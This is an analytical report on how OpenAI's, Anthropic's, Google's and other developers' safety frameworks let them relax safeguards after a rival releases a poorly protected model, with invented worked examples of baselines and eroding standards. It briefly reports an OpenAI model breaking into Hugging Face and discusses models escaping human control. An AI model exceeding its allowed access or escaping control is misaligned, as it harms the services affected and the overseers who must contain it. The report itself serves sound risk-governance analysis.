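OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires "in that capability area" once it has confirmed the rival's conduct, so a competitor's poorly safeguarded biology model can't justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI has set no limit on how far it can lower safeguards within the affected area.

The clause covers Critical models as well as High ones, so it could weaken OpenAI's promise to halt development. If a rival had already built a Critical model with poor protection, OpenAI could lower its own standard for safeguards and resume work sooner, although the clause does not lift the halt directly.

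Under OpenAI's clause, an adjustment to safeguards must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI makes this assessment itself and has put no number on "meaningfully". The test also excludes smaller disasters, because OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm. Read literally, the condition would let OpenAI reduce safeguards in a way that made an attack with 200 victims more likely, as long as the risk of a much larger disaster stayed about the same.

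OpenAI says the rival may already have raised the baseline risk in the world. It would therefore seem to measure the added risk from relaxing its own safeguards against the level of risk after the rival's release, so the rival's contribution would not count against OpenAI. Some companies go further and build a comparison with available tools or models into the thresholds themselves.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. This helps prevent it from relaxing safeguards quietly, but the requirement has no deadline and does not specify what the acknowledgment must contain. One sentence in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, might be enough. By contrast, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gives the company 30 days to publish material changes to that document, along with its reasons.

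Finally, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. This limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but not by much if the rival has almost none, since OpenAI's need only be slightly stronger. If a second company then released a similar model with even weaker safeguards, OpenAI could invoke the clause again and compare its safeguards with that company's.

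The "level" of safeguards at two companies may also be hard to compare, since one might have stronger refusals while the other checks its customers more carefully. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework contains little about how much assurance safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Without a common measure, OpenAI could choose the comparison that favoured it. OpenAI also has not specified who would receive the supporting information.

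OpenAI created no separate procedure for deciding whether to relax its requirements, so the chief executive presumably has the final say, as usual, unless the board steps in. The company has a conflict of interest in these decisions because it would benefit from weaker requirements.

The clause has no expiry date and does not require OpenAI to restore the old requirements. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it would have to improve them if the rival's caught up. But if the rival withdrew its model, OpenAI would have no comparison to meet and could keep the lower requirements until it next revised its framework. It has promised to review the framework at least once a year.

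The exception drew criticism as soon as OpenAI announced it. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the sentence in the announcement containing "we may adjust our requirements". The next sentence lists the conditions, so it is a little unfair to OpenAI to read the first as an open permission. The conditions are real constraints, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

A less noticed part of the framework may give OpenAI more freedom than the adjustment clause does. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. It could therefore find OpenAI's safeguards sufficient partly because a competitor has already deployed a poorly protected model. Because this would be an ordinary judgement about sufficiency, OpenAI would not have to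 announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This applies only after a rival has deployed such a model, but OpenAI might then never need the adjustment clause.

### Anthropic's earlier exceptions

Before OpenAI's clause drew attention in 2025, Anthropic had reserved a similar power in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless work on AI was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and where AI would help with the defence.

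This exception was much narrower than OpenAI's and had a different rationale. Anthropic imagined that it might need a more powerful model to stop somebody else's, not that its own safeguards would be pointless once a competitor had dropped theirs. A company that merely sold a chatbot with poor filters would therefore not have triggered the exception. Anthropic also said it would act only in consultation with government authorities, which is weaker than needing their permission but would have brought someone outside the company into the decision beforehand.

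In October 2024, six months before OpenAI introduced its clause, Anthropic replaced its earlier exception with a broader one. The new exception applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic required of itself. The rival's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world. If both conditions were met, Anthropic "might decide" to lower its required safeguards. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, still included the exception.

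The words "on track" let Anthropic lower its requirements based on a forecast. The rival might then run into technical trouble or add strong safeguards before release. OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has at least developed a system. Anthropic had some reason to want an earlier trigger, since safeguards and training runs must be planned months ahead, but a company that acts earlier is likely to have weaker evidence.

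Anthropic also justified relaxing its safeguards by stating in advance that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." OpenAI made the equivalent point a condition that it has to assess each time. A company under pressure might reach the same conclusion under either policy, but OpenAI's assessment could find that the condition isn't met.

If Anthropic used the exception, it would acknowledge "the overall level of risk posed by AI systems (including ours)". That would be more uncomfortable than OpenAI's statement, which need only admit that OpenAI has changed its requirements. But Anthropic's promise did not include the word "publicly" or set a minimum level for the remaining safeguards.

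Anthropic also promised to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to reduce the risk to acceptable levels through regulation. None of the three companies' other competitor exceptions includes a promise to address the total risk. The promise would be difficult to enforce, since Anthropic named no sum or deadline, and American regulation might do little about a rival based in another country. Still, Anthropic treated lower safeguards as a problem for governments to fix, whereas OpenAI's clause would let them remain without further action. Anthropic's 2026 policy deals with rivals separately, in an appendix.

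### Google's changing wording

The first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, did not mention measuring risk against competitors. In February 2025, Google added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Google's wording was the loosest in the three companies' policies. It could have applied if other organisations had not adopted similar protocols, even if no rival had built a dangerous model or come close to doing so. Google did not specify how many organisations had to be without such protocols. The wording could also have covered Google's protocols in general, whereas OpenAI's clause affects one area of risk at a time.

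Google removed the sentence in September 2025, less than eight months after adding it, but kept some of the reasoning behind it. According to the extracts that Williams and colleagues reproduce, Google still wrote in version 3.0 of the framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value if other developers of equally dangerous models don't apply them. It added that adopting them would protect society effectively only if "all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Google stated this as an opinion about which safeguards work and did not claim a right to drop them, but the opinion gives it a ready argument for doing so.

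Google's wording on security went further because it allowed the recommended safeguards to change. The framework recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, mainly to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Google wrote that it might adjust these levels if, for example, its model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This makes some sense, because heavily protecting Google's copy prevents very little if anyone can download an equally capable model.

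But the condition is broader than that example, because "publicly available" could include a model that customers can use online but cannot download. A thief would still have to break into the rival's servers to get that model's weights. Google also allowed an adjustment, regardless of what competitors did, if it judged that the benefits of publishing its own weights outweighed the risks.

Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit comparisons with open models when a company decides on its security, but they are less sure it permits them for other safeguards. If they are right, Google's security wording would be easier to defend in Europe than an exception that also covered misuse filters. The February sentence did not distinguish between security and other safeguards.

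### The three exceptions compared

The table uses the wording in force in late 2025. All three companies decide for themselves whether the facts justify a change.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | Publicly available models are about as capable and have weaker security |
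| What may change | Safeguards in the same risk area | Required safeguards | Security levels |
| Proof | "Rigorous" confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk does not meaningfully rise | No stated standard; Anthropic expects its added risk to be small | No stated standard |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement, with information showing that its safeguards exceed the rival's | Acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI, including its own | None stated |
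| Remaining floor | More protective than the rival | None stated | None stated |
| Further duty | None | Press the US government to regulate | None |
| Way back | None stated, though the floor rises if the rival improves | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI's exception has the strongest conditions on paper. It is the only one that sets a minimum level of safeguards, and the only one that requires the company to confirm the rival's conduct before responding. Google's covers the fewest safeguards but places almost no conditions on the company. Anthropic's allowed the earliest response, though its promise to seek regulation went beyond anything in the other two.

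The companies present these exceptions as responses to another developer's bad behaviour, but none promises to restore its safeguards when that behaviour ends. This is a serious gap in all of the clauses.

### One invented case under three policies

Suppose an invented company, Halden, is training a model that will be able to guide novices through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a model with the same ability, and each company's safeguards stop 98 of 100 attempts to get that help. All three are following the late-2025 wording of their promises.

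In March, Halden announces that training will finish within weeks and that it plans only a basic filter. If Anthropic judges the danger to the world serious enough, it can lower its required safeguards immediately, because Halden is about to pass the threshold. OpenAI has to wait until Halden has developed the model, and even then it would struggle to confirm what an unreleased model can do. Google has no public model to compare with its own, so the example in its security wording doesn't apply yet.

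In May, Halden puts the model on sale. Independent testers find that its filter stops 20 out of 100 attempts, and a leak shows that Halden protects the weights badly. OpenAI can now test the model and reasonably argue that it has confirmed the facts. OpenAI's floor would allow it to reduce the number of attempts its own filter stops from 98 to 21. The condition on overall risk is the more important limit, because OpenAI would have to conclude that a second source of help makes little difference to the danger. If it settled on 60, it would have to announce the change and share evidence that 60 is better than Halden's 20.

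Anthropic could go down to 20 or lower. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own model's share, and start arguing for regulation in Washington. Google could reduce the security around its weights by arguing that Halden's would be easier to steal. Its wording on security wouldn't justify weakening the filters that stop misuse, but its general remarks about safeguards that others don't share would support an argument for that too.

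In September, after a public scandal, Halden improves its filter until it stops 90 attempts out of 100. OpenAI's safeguards, which stop 60, are no longer more protective than Halden's, so OpenAI would have to raise that number above 90 to keep relying on the clause, though not necessarily back to 98. Anthropic and Google could leave their lower levels in place. If Halden closed down instead, OpenAI could probably stay at 60 as well.

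Stelling and colleagues found that no company had published a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, so in a real case outsiders would not have figures like 98, 60 and 20 to compare. They might see only an announcement that OpenAI had adjusted its requirements and that these still exceeded a competitor's.

### Whether OpenAI's clause is still in force

OpenAI's clause appears to remain in place as of late 2026, since the company has apparently not yet published the rewritten framework it announced in August. Constantin reports that OpenAI decided on the rewrite because of the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and because an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Neither event involved a competitor with weak safeguards, so they give little indication of whether the next version will include the clause.

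OpenAI has also continued to apply the 2025 framework, including the levels that can trigger the clause. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 announcement as the source of its rules. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November, more than a year and a half after that announcement, OpenAI gave the same rating to another model, whose predecessor it had rated High.

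The Frontier Governance Framework has no competitor exception to its own deployment rule. It applies alongside the older document and covers much smaller disasters, so a reduction in safeguards that the older clause allows could still break the newer rule. Competitors may still influence the result, because OpenAI lists "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments.

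### Whether anyone has used such a clause

There is little evidence about whether companies have used these clauses. Williams and colleagues describe the relevant wording at six companies in October 2025 but give no example of a company relying on it. They studied what the policies allowed, not how companies behaved, so the lack of an example does not show that no company has done so.

The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that OpenAI did not use its clause. It responded to Astra's Critical rating by requiring stronger safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal, it also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI therefore did not always respond to competition by relaxing its rules, but it may have done so for another model.

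OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly any change it makes under the clause, so if it announces none, it probably has not used the clause. A lack of announcements from the other two companies is weaker evidence. Google made no promise to disclose a change in its security levels, and Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk but did not say where it would do so. Even at OpenAI, a rival's release could influence the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, without any announcement.

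## Risk thresholds measured against models already available

A company can let a rival's release weaken its promises without writing an exception, by defining a risk threshold as a comparison with whatever is already available. Each new release then makes the threshold harder to cross.

An exception applies only after a company has found its model dangerous, and it lowers the safeguards that the finding requires. If the threshold itself measures risk against models already available, the company may never make that finding, and then no requirement to halt or add safeguards takes effect. OpenAI's exception at least obliges it to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, whereas a model that stays below a threshold needs none of the safeguards attached to that threshold.

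### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta built its first framework, published in February 2025, around a comparison of this kind. Meta promised to stop developing any model it rated critical, which meant that the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had described and that Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta explained in its glossary that the scenario must be one that "would not occur without this particular model".

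A model does not meet that test if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose two companies release models that can each guide an attacker through an entire scenario. An attacker who lost access to one could use the other, so neither model is essential, and therefore neither is critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

Meta also promised not to release models in its next tier, high risk, which covered models that gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario. It measured uplift against a control group that could use existing resources, including textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". A model no better than one already on sale would therefore show little uplift, and Meta could rate it moderate risk and release it.

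Meta's framework also covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that nobody could yet bring about with existing tools and resources. If those tools included a rival's model, a catastrophe that the model had made possible would no longer be net new. Meta reserved the right to remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so a rival's release could in principle have led Meta to remove that catastrophe from the framework.

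Meta's April 2026 framework closes much of this gap. A model now needs safeguards if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, even if other models could too. Meta also rewrote the "net new" criterion so that the baseline is what people could do without general-purpose AI. Its cyberattack scenarios used to compare a model's cost with the black-market price of criminal services, which might fall as criminals adopted AI. They now compare cost and time with what is feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's model no longer affects the comparison.

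Rivals' models may still affect Meta's risk ratings. Meta's chemical and biological scenarios don't include the new comparison, and its table of thresholds doesn't give a baseline for "substantially contribute". The old "uniquely enable" test also remains in places as a second route to a critical rating. A rival's release could mean that a Meta model no longer meets that test, though the model would probably remain high-risk and Meta would still need safeguards before deploying it.

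For each new model, Meta also picks a "reference class" of comparable models, including its own and other companies'. It uses them to predict the new model's risks and choose tests. When it judges how much risk remains after safeguards, it considers the comparable models' test results and reported incidents. Other companies' models can therefore influence Meta's judgement, but they do not set the threshold.

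### Microsoft's and Amazon's comparisons

Microsoft's February 2025 framework was more explicit about other companies' models. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft considered the "marginal capability uplift" that a model provides over other available tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models", whose weights anyone can download. Because the comparison is with "currently" available models, each stronger open-weight release raises the baseline that Microsoft's next model must exceed to show any uplift.

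Singling out open-weight models makes sense because their developers cannot recall them and an attacker can use their full abilities. But Microsoft gave them only as an example of available tools, and its wording does not exclude a rival's closed model.

In its framework from the same month, Amazon asked whether a model gave material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". It did not say whether those tools included other AI models. Williams and colleagues think they might, which seems the natural reading, since a released chatbot is an existing tool. Amazon could also read the phrase more narrowly, to mean tools such as search engines and laboratory software, and outsiders could not use the text to rule out either reading.

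Such loose wording is common across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) asks whether a model significantly enables non-experts to create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources". A company could count a competitor's chatbot among those resources or leave it out.

| Framework | What the company compares its model with | Are other AI models named? | Can a rival's release move the baseline? |
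|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model; in uplift studies, existing resources | Yes, in the definition of uplift studies | Yes |
| Meta, April 2026 | For cyberattacks, a world without frontier AI; elsewhere mostly unstated | Yes, but as a reference class | Not for cyberattacks; possibly elsewhere |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information | Yes, open-weight models | Yes |
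| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | No | Yes, if "tools" includes models |

### Fixed and moving baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen call the two kinds of baseline "pre-AI" and "post-AI". A pre-AI baseline is fixed and leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it changes as new models are released. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that these did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used.

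*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance and a company's own previous model as other baselines in use. Because baselines differ, a reader can see the word "uplift" in a threshold and still know very little about how dangerous a model must be to cross it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets an unusually clear fixed baseline for one of its thresholds, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. If a rival released a model that could replace those specialists, an Anthropic model with the same ability would still cross the threshold.

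Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, and the footnote is in version 3.4, from July, the newest version METR lists. The footnote gives 2023 only as an example, and only for this threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and names no baseline. Crossing either threshold calls for the protections Anthropic plans to apply and stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to halt.

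Fixed baselines also suit risks unrelated to weapons. Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares the pace of AI progress with the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without significant help from AI. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement uses the pace of 2024. A moving baseline would make little sense here, because it would rise as progress accelerated and make the acceleration harder to detect.

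### One model tested against both baselines

Suppose a company asks groups of novices to complete a laboratory exercise that stands in for one stage of making a weapon. It has promised to halt if its model raises their success rate by at least 20 percentage points over the baseline. The success rate is 10% with the tools of 2023, 15% with the best model on the market in January, and 40% with the company's new model. In March, a rival releases the weights of another model, and 32% of novices succeed with it.

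| | January | April, after the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the company's model | 40% | 40% |
| Success with the tools of 2023 | 10% | 10% |
| Rise over the fixed baseline | 30 points: crossed | 30 points: crossed |
| Success with the best model already released | 15% | 32% |
| Rise over the moving baseline | 25 points: crossed | 8 points: not crossed |

The choice of baseline makes no difference in January, but by April it determines whether the company has to halt, even though its model and its promise haven't changed. Under the moving baseline, a company that halted in January could resume in April without improving its safeguards. A company that expected the rival's release could delay its test until then.

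The result also depends on how the company tests the rival's model. If the rival had instead sold online access to its model, with refusals that kept novices' success down to 18%, the company's model would raise that rate by 22 points and cross the threshold. But if the company compared the two models with their refusals removed, the difference would be 8 points again. That comparison is fair for a model anyone can download and retrain, but for a closed model it counts help that customers can't easily get.

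A company's own releases raise a similar problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes the company's earlier systems or only its competitors'. If earlier systems count, the company could release its 40% model in April and then one at 55%, because the second adds only 15 points to the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" when a developer compares an open-weight release with its previous one.

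*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also asks whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. Counting them would let the company in the example skip the halt in January based on a forecast. The paper warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also advises stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The 20 percentage points in the example are an absolute increase, but the baseline can still move.

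### What outsiders can see

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of its exception. A company that measures risk against models already available doesn't need to invoke an exception when a rival's release raises its threshold, so it has nothing to announce. Its staff run the usual tests and accurately report that the model did not reach the threshold. Readers can't tell whether that is because the model is weak or because a rival's model is strong unless the company also publishes the baseline it used and that baseline's score.

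A baseline that moves with the models already available may be an easier way out of a promise than an exception, though the exceptions have drawn more criticism. To use an exception, a company must decide to depart from its normal requirements, and somebody has to defend that decision. When the threshold is a comparison with available models, a routine test result can remove the same requirements, perhaps without anybody at the company thinking of this as relaxing them.

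Some disclosure rules would help. Meta promises to publish test results for its reference class alongside those of a new model, so readers should be able to see how far the new model is ahead of the others. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which type of baseline they use. At modest cost, companies could also run their uplift studies with two control groups, one using the tools of 2023 and the other using current models, and publish both results. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk makes any weakening visible, because outsiders then have a fixed point to compare with.

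Anthropic allows comparisons with rivals at a later stage, when it decides whether to go ahead. In its regular risk reports, it must state whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. If it finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers' models, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its assessment. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic makes the comparison itself and may redact the public version of the report, but it can't use a rival's release to claim that a dangerous model never crossed a threshold.

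### The case for comparing with what is available

If releasing a model would change very little, because attackers can already download an equally capable one, costly safeguards may be hard to justify. Strict filters can also block legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers. A company might reasonably prefer to put its effort where it would make more difference.

A baseline fixed in 2023 also becomes less useful over time. As models improve, more of them will far outperform the tools of that year, including small models well behind the best open-weight ones. Under a fixed threshold, a start-up with a mediocre model might need the same protections as the industry's leader. A control group limited to old tools will also resemble real attackers less and less, since attackers will use whatever they can get.

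The risk a model adds to what already exists is easier to measure than its total risk. Williams and colleagues, who are critical of comparisons with competitors, accept that this marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their total probability well. In their biosecurity example, one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already study may add relatively little risk, while a laboratory that starts work on a new pathogen adds a new danger. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and in other industries the comparison usually raises safety. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths, and European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

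The case for measuring risk against available models is strongest when a new model adds nothing to what people can already download. It weakens as the alternative becomes harder to get or easier to withdraw. A company that publishes its weights while a rival offers a closed model cannot take them back if the rival later takes that model offline. Even when the alternative is permanent, the argument rests on the disputed assumption that a second dangerous model adds little to the total risk.

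*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally prefers marginal measures for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for new dangers, such as an AI system that escapes human control. An attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from another, but each additional model that might escape control adds another possible escape to prevent.

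## Whether matching a less careful rival leaves total risk unchanged

Companies that reserve the right to relax their safeguards after a rival's release rely on an argument with three premises: the rival's model already creates the danger, strict safeguards on one more such model remove little of it, and those safeguards take time and money. If all three are true, a company that keeps its safeguards spends time and money but makes the world hardly any safer.

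Williams and colleagues found versions of the first two premises in the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. The other companies they studied gave no detailed justification. No framework mentioned competitive disadvantage, but Williams and colleagues think it may be part of the motive. They also point out that strict safeguards can benefit a company commercially. A reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff, prepare a company for regulation, and protect it after an incident. These benefits are hard to measure, and in a close race the cost of delay could easily exceed them. The premise that one company's safeguards do little to reduce the danger is much more doubtful.

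### Judging the rival's model and safeguards

Before a company can claim that relaxing its safeguards is harmless, it must judge that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

The first two judgments are difficult for reasons besides secrecy and exaggerated claims. Companies test their models in different ways, so their published results may not be comparable. They can also achieve the same protection with different safeguards, for example when one company removes dangerous material from its training data and another trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring even their own safeguards.

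A company that underrates a rival's safeguards may relax its own, and overrating another rival's doesn't offset this, because it only leaves the company's safeguards as they were. The chance of making the harmful mistake grows with the number of rivals the company watches. For example, if it had a 10% chance of wrongly judging any one careful rival to be careless, and its errors were independent, it would have a 41% chance of making at least one such mistake among five careful rivals. Commercial pressure probably makes this worse, since a company that wants to release its model has a reason to think well of its own safeguards and badly of its rivals'.

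### Misuse

Even if the company has judged its rival correctly, whether it can safely relax its own precautions depends on the kind of harm. The companies' argument is strongest for misuse, because an attacker who can already get help from one model may not need another.

Williams and colleagues imagine a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon when a poorly protected model is already available. They identify three conditions that must hold for relaxing the safeguards on a second, equally capable model to make no difference.

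Matching a less careful rival leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model. They may not, because information about a model's dangerous abilities is often not public, and many people will try the chatbot they have heard of. If that chatbot refuses, some will give up. A well-known company that relaxes its filters could therefore help attackers who would never have found its obscure rival.

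Attackers must also be able to switch easily to the model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, but running a downloaded model takes computing power and some technical skill, so moving from an online service to an open-weight model can be hard. This is a problem for the clauses because a company can most easily confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak when the rival has published its weights, which is also when an unskilled attacker may find the rival's model hardest to use.

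Finally, using both models must give attackers no more help than using one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, since models have different strengths. One might be better at planning laboratory work and the other at explaining why an experiment failed. An attacker with both could get further than with either alone, even if the two models scored the same overall on a test of dangerous abilities.

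OpenAI's clause also allows a larger gap in ability between the two models than this analysis does. A rival's model that has just reached High could be far less useful to an attacker than an OpenAI model about to reach Critical. Weaker safeguards on OpenAI's model would then give attackers help they could not get from the rival's model.

The argument that matching a less careful rival leaves total risk unchanged is strongest for a skilled attacker who has already downloaded a very capable model. But many thresholds for known weapons concern novices, who are less likely to know which models are badly protected or how to run one themselves.

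### Accidents

Accidental harm depends on how many people use a model, so a rival's carelessness does little to excuse a company's own. Williams and colleagues cite examples such as chatbots that worsen users' mental health, assist suicide attempts or give bad health advice.

Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard seriously harms one user in a million. A careless company with 10 million users would harm 10 people. If a company that had been protecting 90 million other users with the same safeguard then dropped it, 90 more people would be harmed, and the total would rise from 10 to 100.

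This objection seems decisive wherever it applies, but few of these harms are of the kind or size that OpenAI's exception covers.

### Loss of control

Each additional model that might escape human control adds to the total risk. Suppose two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control. The chance that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the risk from one model alone. With ten such models, the total would be about 9.6%.

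The 1.99% figure assumes that the two companies' models fail independently. If both companies used the same flawed training method, their models might fail in the same circumstances, and the total risk could stay closer to 1%. The total could also exceed 1.99%, since Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. Nobody has good figures for these effects, but a company would need strong evidence that the failures overlap before it could assume that its own model added almost no risk.

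A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, gives a rougher estimate that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. It compares the developer to a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. That laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing one over a year, however many other laboratories are just as careless.

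A commenter disputes the estimate with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The total chance of disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two, so the third adds only about three percentage points. The arithmetic is right, and it limits the objection. But the third developer adds so little only because disaster is already almost certain, and few companies would want to give that reason.

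### How standards could fall across the industry

A company might correctly conclude that relaxing its own precautions adds little risk and still contribute to a large increase in total risk. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version of this problem and a gradual one.

In the sudden version, the least responsible company releases a poorly protected model, and several competitors at once lower their safeguards to the same level to avoid falling behind. That company may have acted for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Under its 2025 framework, for example, Meta weighed a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, which could have led it to choose lighter safeguards. Other companies could then have compared their own safeguards with Meta's.

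In an invented example, four companies have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a careless fifth company scores 40. Each of the four relaxes its safeguards as far as its policy allows, which is to 5 points above its weakest rival. If they all measure correctly, they drop to 45, half their original score, and stay there because the weakest rival is still at 40.

Now suppose that each of the four underestimates its weakest rival by 10 points.

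| Round | Weakest rival's true score | Score the four companies give it | Their own new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

After one round, the four are less protected than the careless company they were responding to, and from then on they react to one another. They reach 5 in the seventh round and stop there only because nobody can give a rival less than zero.

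The level keeps falling because the error is larger than the margin and more than one company makes it. With an error of 3 points, the companies would settle at 42. If only one company underestimated its rivals by 10 points, it would settle at 35 and the other three at 40. The example is pessimistic, since it assumes that companies always lower their safeguards as far as the promise allows and never learn from their mistakes. It still shows that a promise to stay ahead of the weakest rival works only if companies can measure safeguards to within the margin they promise to keep.

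Total risk can also rise gradually, without any company making a dramatic change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies across the industry relax their safeguards ten times, and that each relaxation raises the total risk by 2% over the level just before it. A company could reasonably call any one of these increases small, but together they compound to an increase of about 22%. After 35 relaxations, the total risk would have doubled.

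A moving baseline hides this total. If the companies had agreed on a limit of 5% above the original level, the third relaxation would have exceeded it by bringing the total increase to 6.1%. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers also prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. Someone would have to track that total, and no single company is well placed to do it.

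### What the companies' replies answer

OpenAI's main protection against these problems is its condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In principle, this answers most of the objections. If OpenAI applied the condition honestly to two models that each carried an independent 1% risk of a loss of control, it would find that the second model nearly doubled the total risk, and it would keep its safeguards. But the condition depends on how well OpenAI judges total risk, which is the hardest of the three judgments to make.

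The condition is also less effective against gradual erosion, because OpenAI assesses only its own adjustment and not the combined effect of every company's. OpenAI and nine other companies might each correctly find that their own 2% increase in risk was not meaningful, even though the combined increase could be.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival addresses the worry about a sudden collapse, as long as companies measure safeguards accurately. In the example, it stops the fall at 45. But OpenAI's clause specifies no margin, so even a small measurement error could put its safeguards below the rival's. The requirement also does not help with accidents or loss of control, because a model slightly safer than a dangerous rival can still add nearly as much risk as the rival did.

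Public acknowledgement is most useful against the gradual erosion of safeguards. If every company announced its adjustments, a regulator or research group could at least count them. To add up the risk, it would also need each company's estimate of how much its own adjustment contributed, which OpenAI has not promised to publish. Announcements could also help attackers find weaker safeguards and give competitors evidence to justify relaxing their own. Secrecy would probably be worse, since it would keep the public uninformed while competitors and attackers could still discover weak filters by trying them.

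The Frontier Model Forum defends flexible standards by criticizing fixed ones. It argues that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed threshold without industry-wide or international standards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. These are fair criticisms of a threshold that a company sets once and never revisits, but they don't show that matching a careless rival leaves total risk unchanged. The Forum doesn't claim that it does, and warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up, and of irresponsible developers who shift the baseline for everyone.

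As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to make the comparison. Sharing information would directly reduce errors in judging rivals. In the four-company example, reducing the error to less than 5 points would be enough to stop the slide.

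The commitment to match the baseline is weaker than OpenAI's promise to exceed the rival's level. If "baseline" means the typical company, standards might hold up fairly well, but if it means the weakest, all four companies could drop to 40. The scheme also depends on information from the companies with the worst safeguards, which have the least reason to provide it.

### Legal liability

A company that relaxes its safeguards may also take on legal risk, which the companies' argument leaves out. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company would struggle to call a harm unforeseeable if it had already recognised the danger, protected against it, and then weakened the protection because of a competitor. If the company had publicly acknowledged the change, an injured person could have a dated record of that decision.

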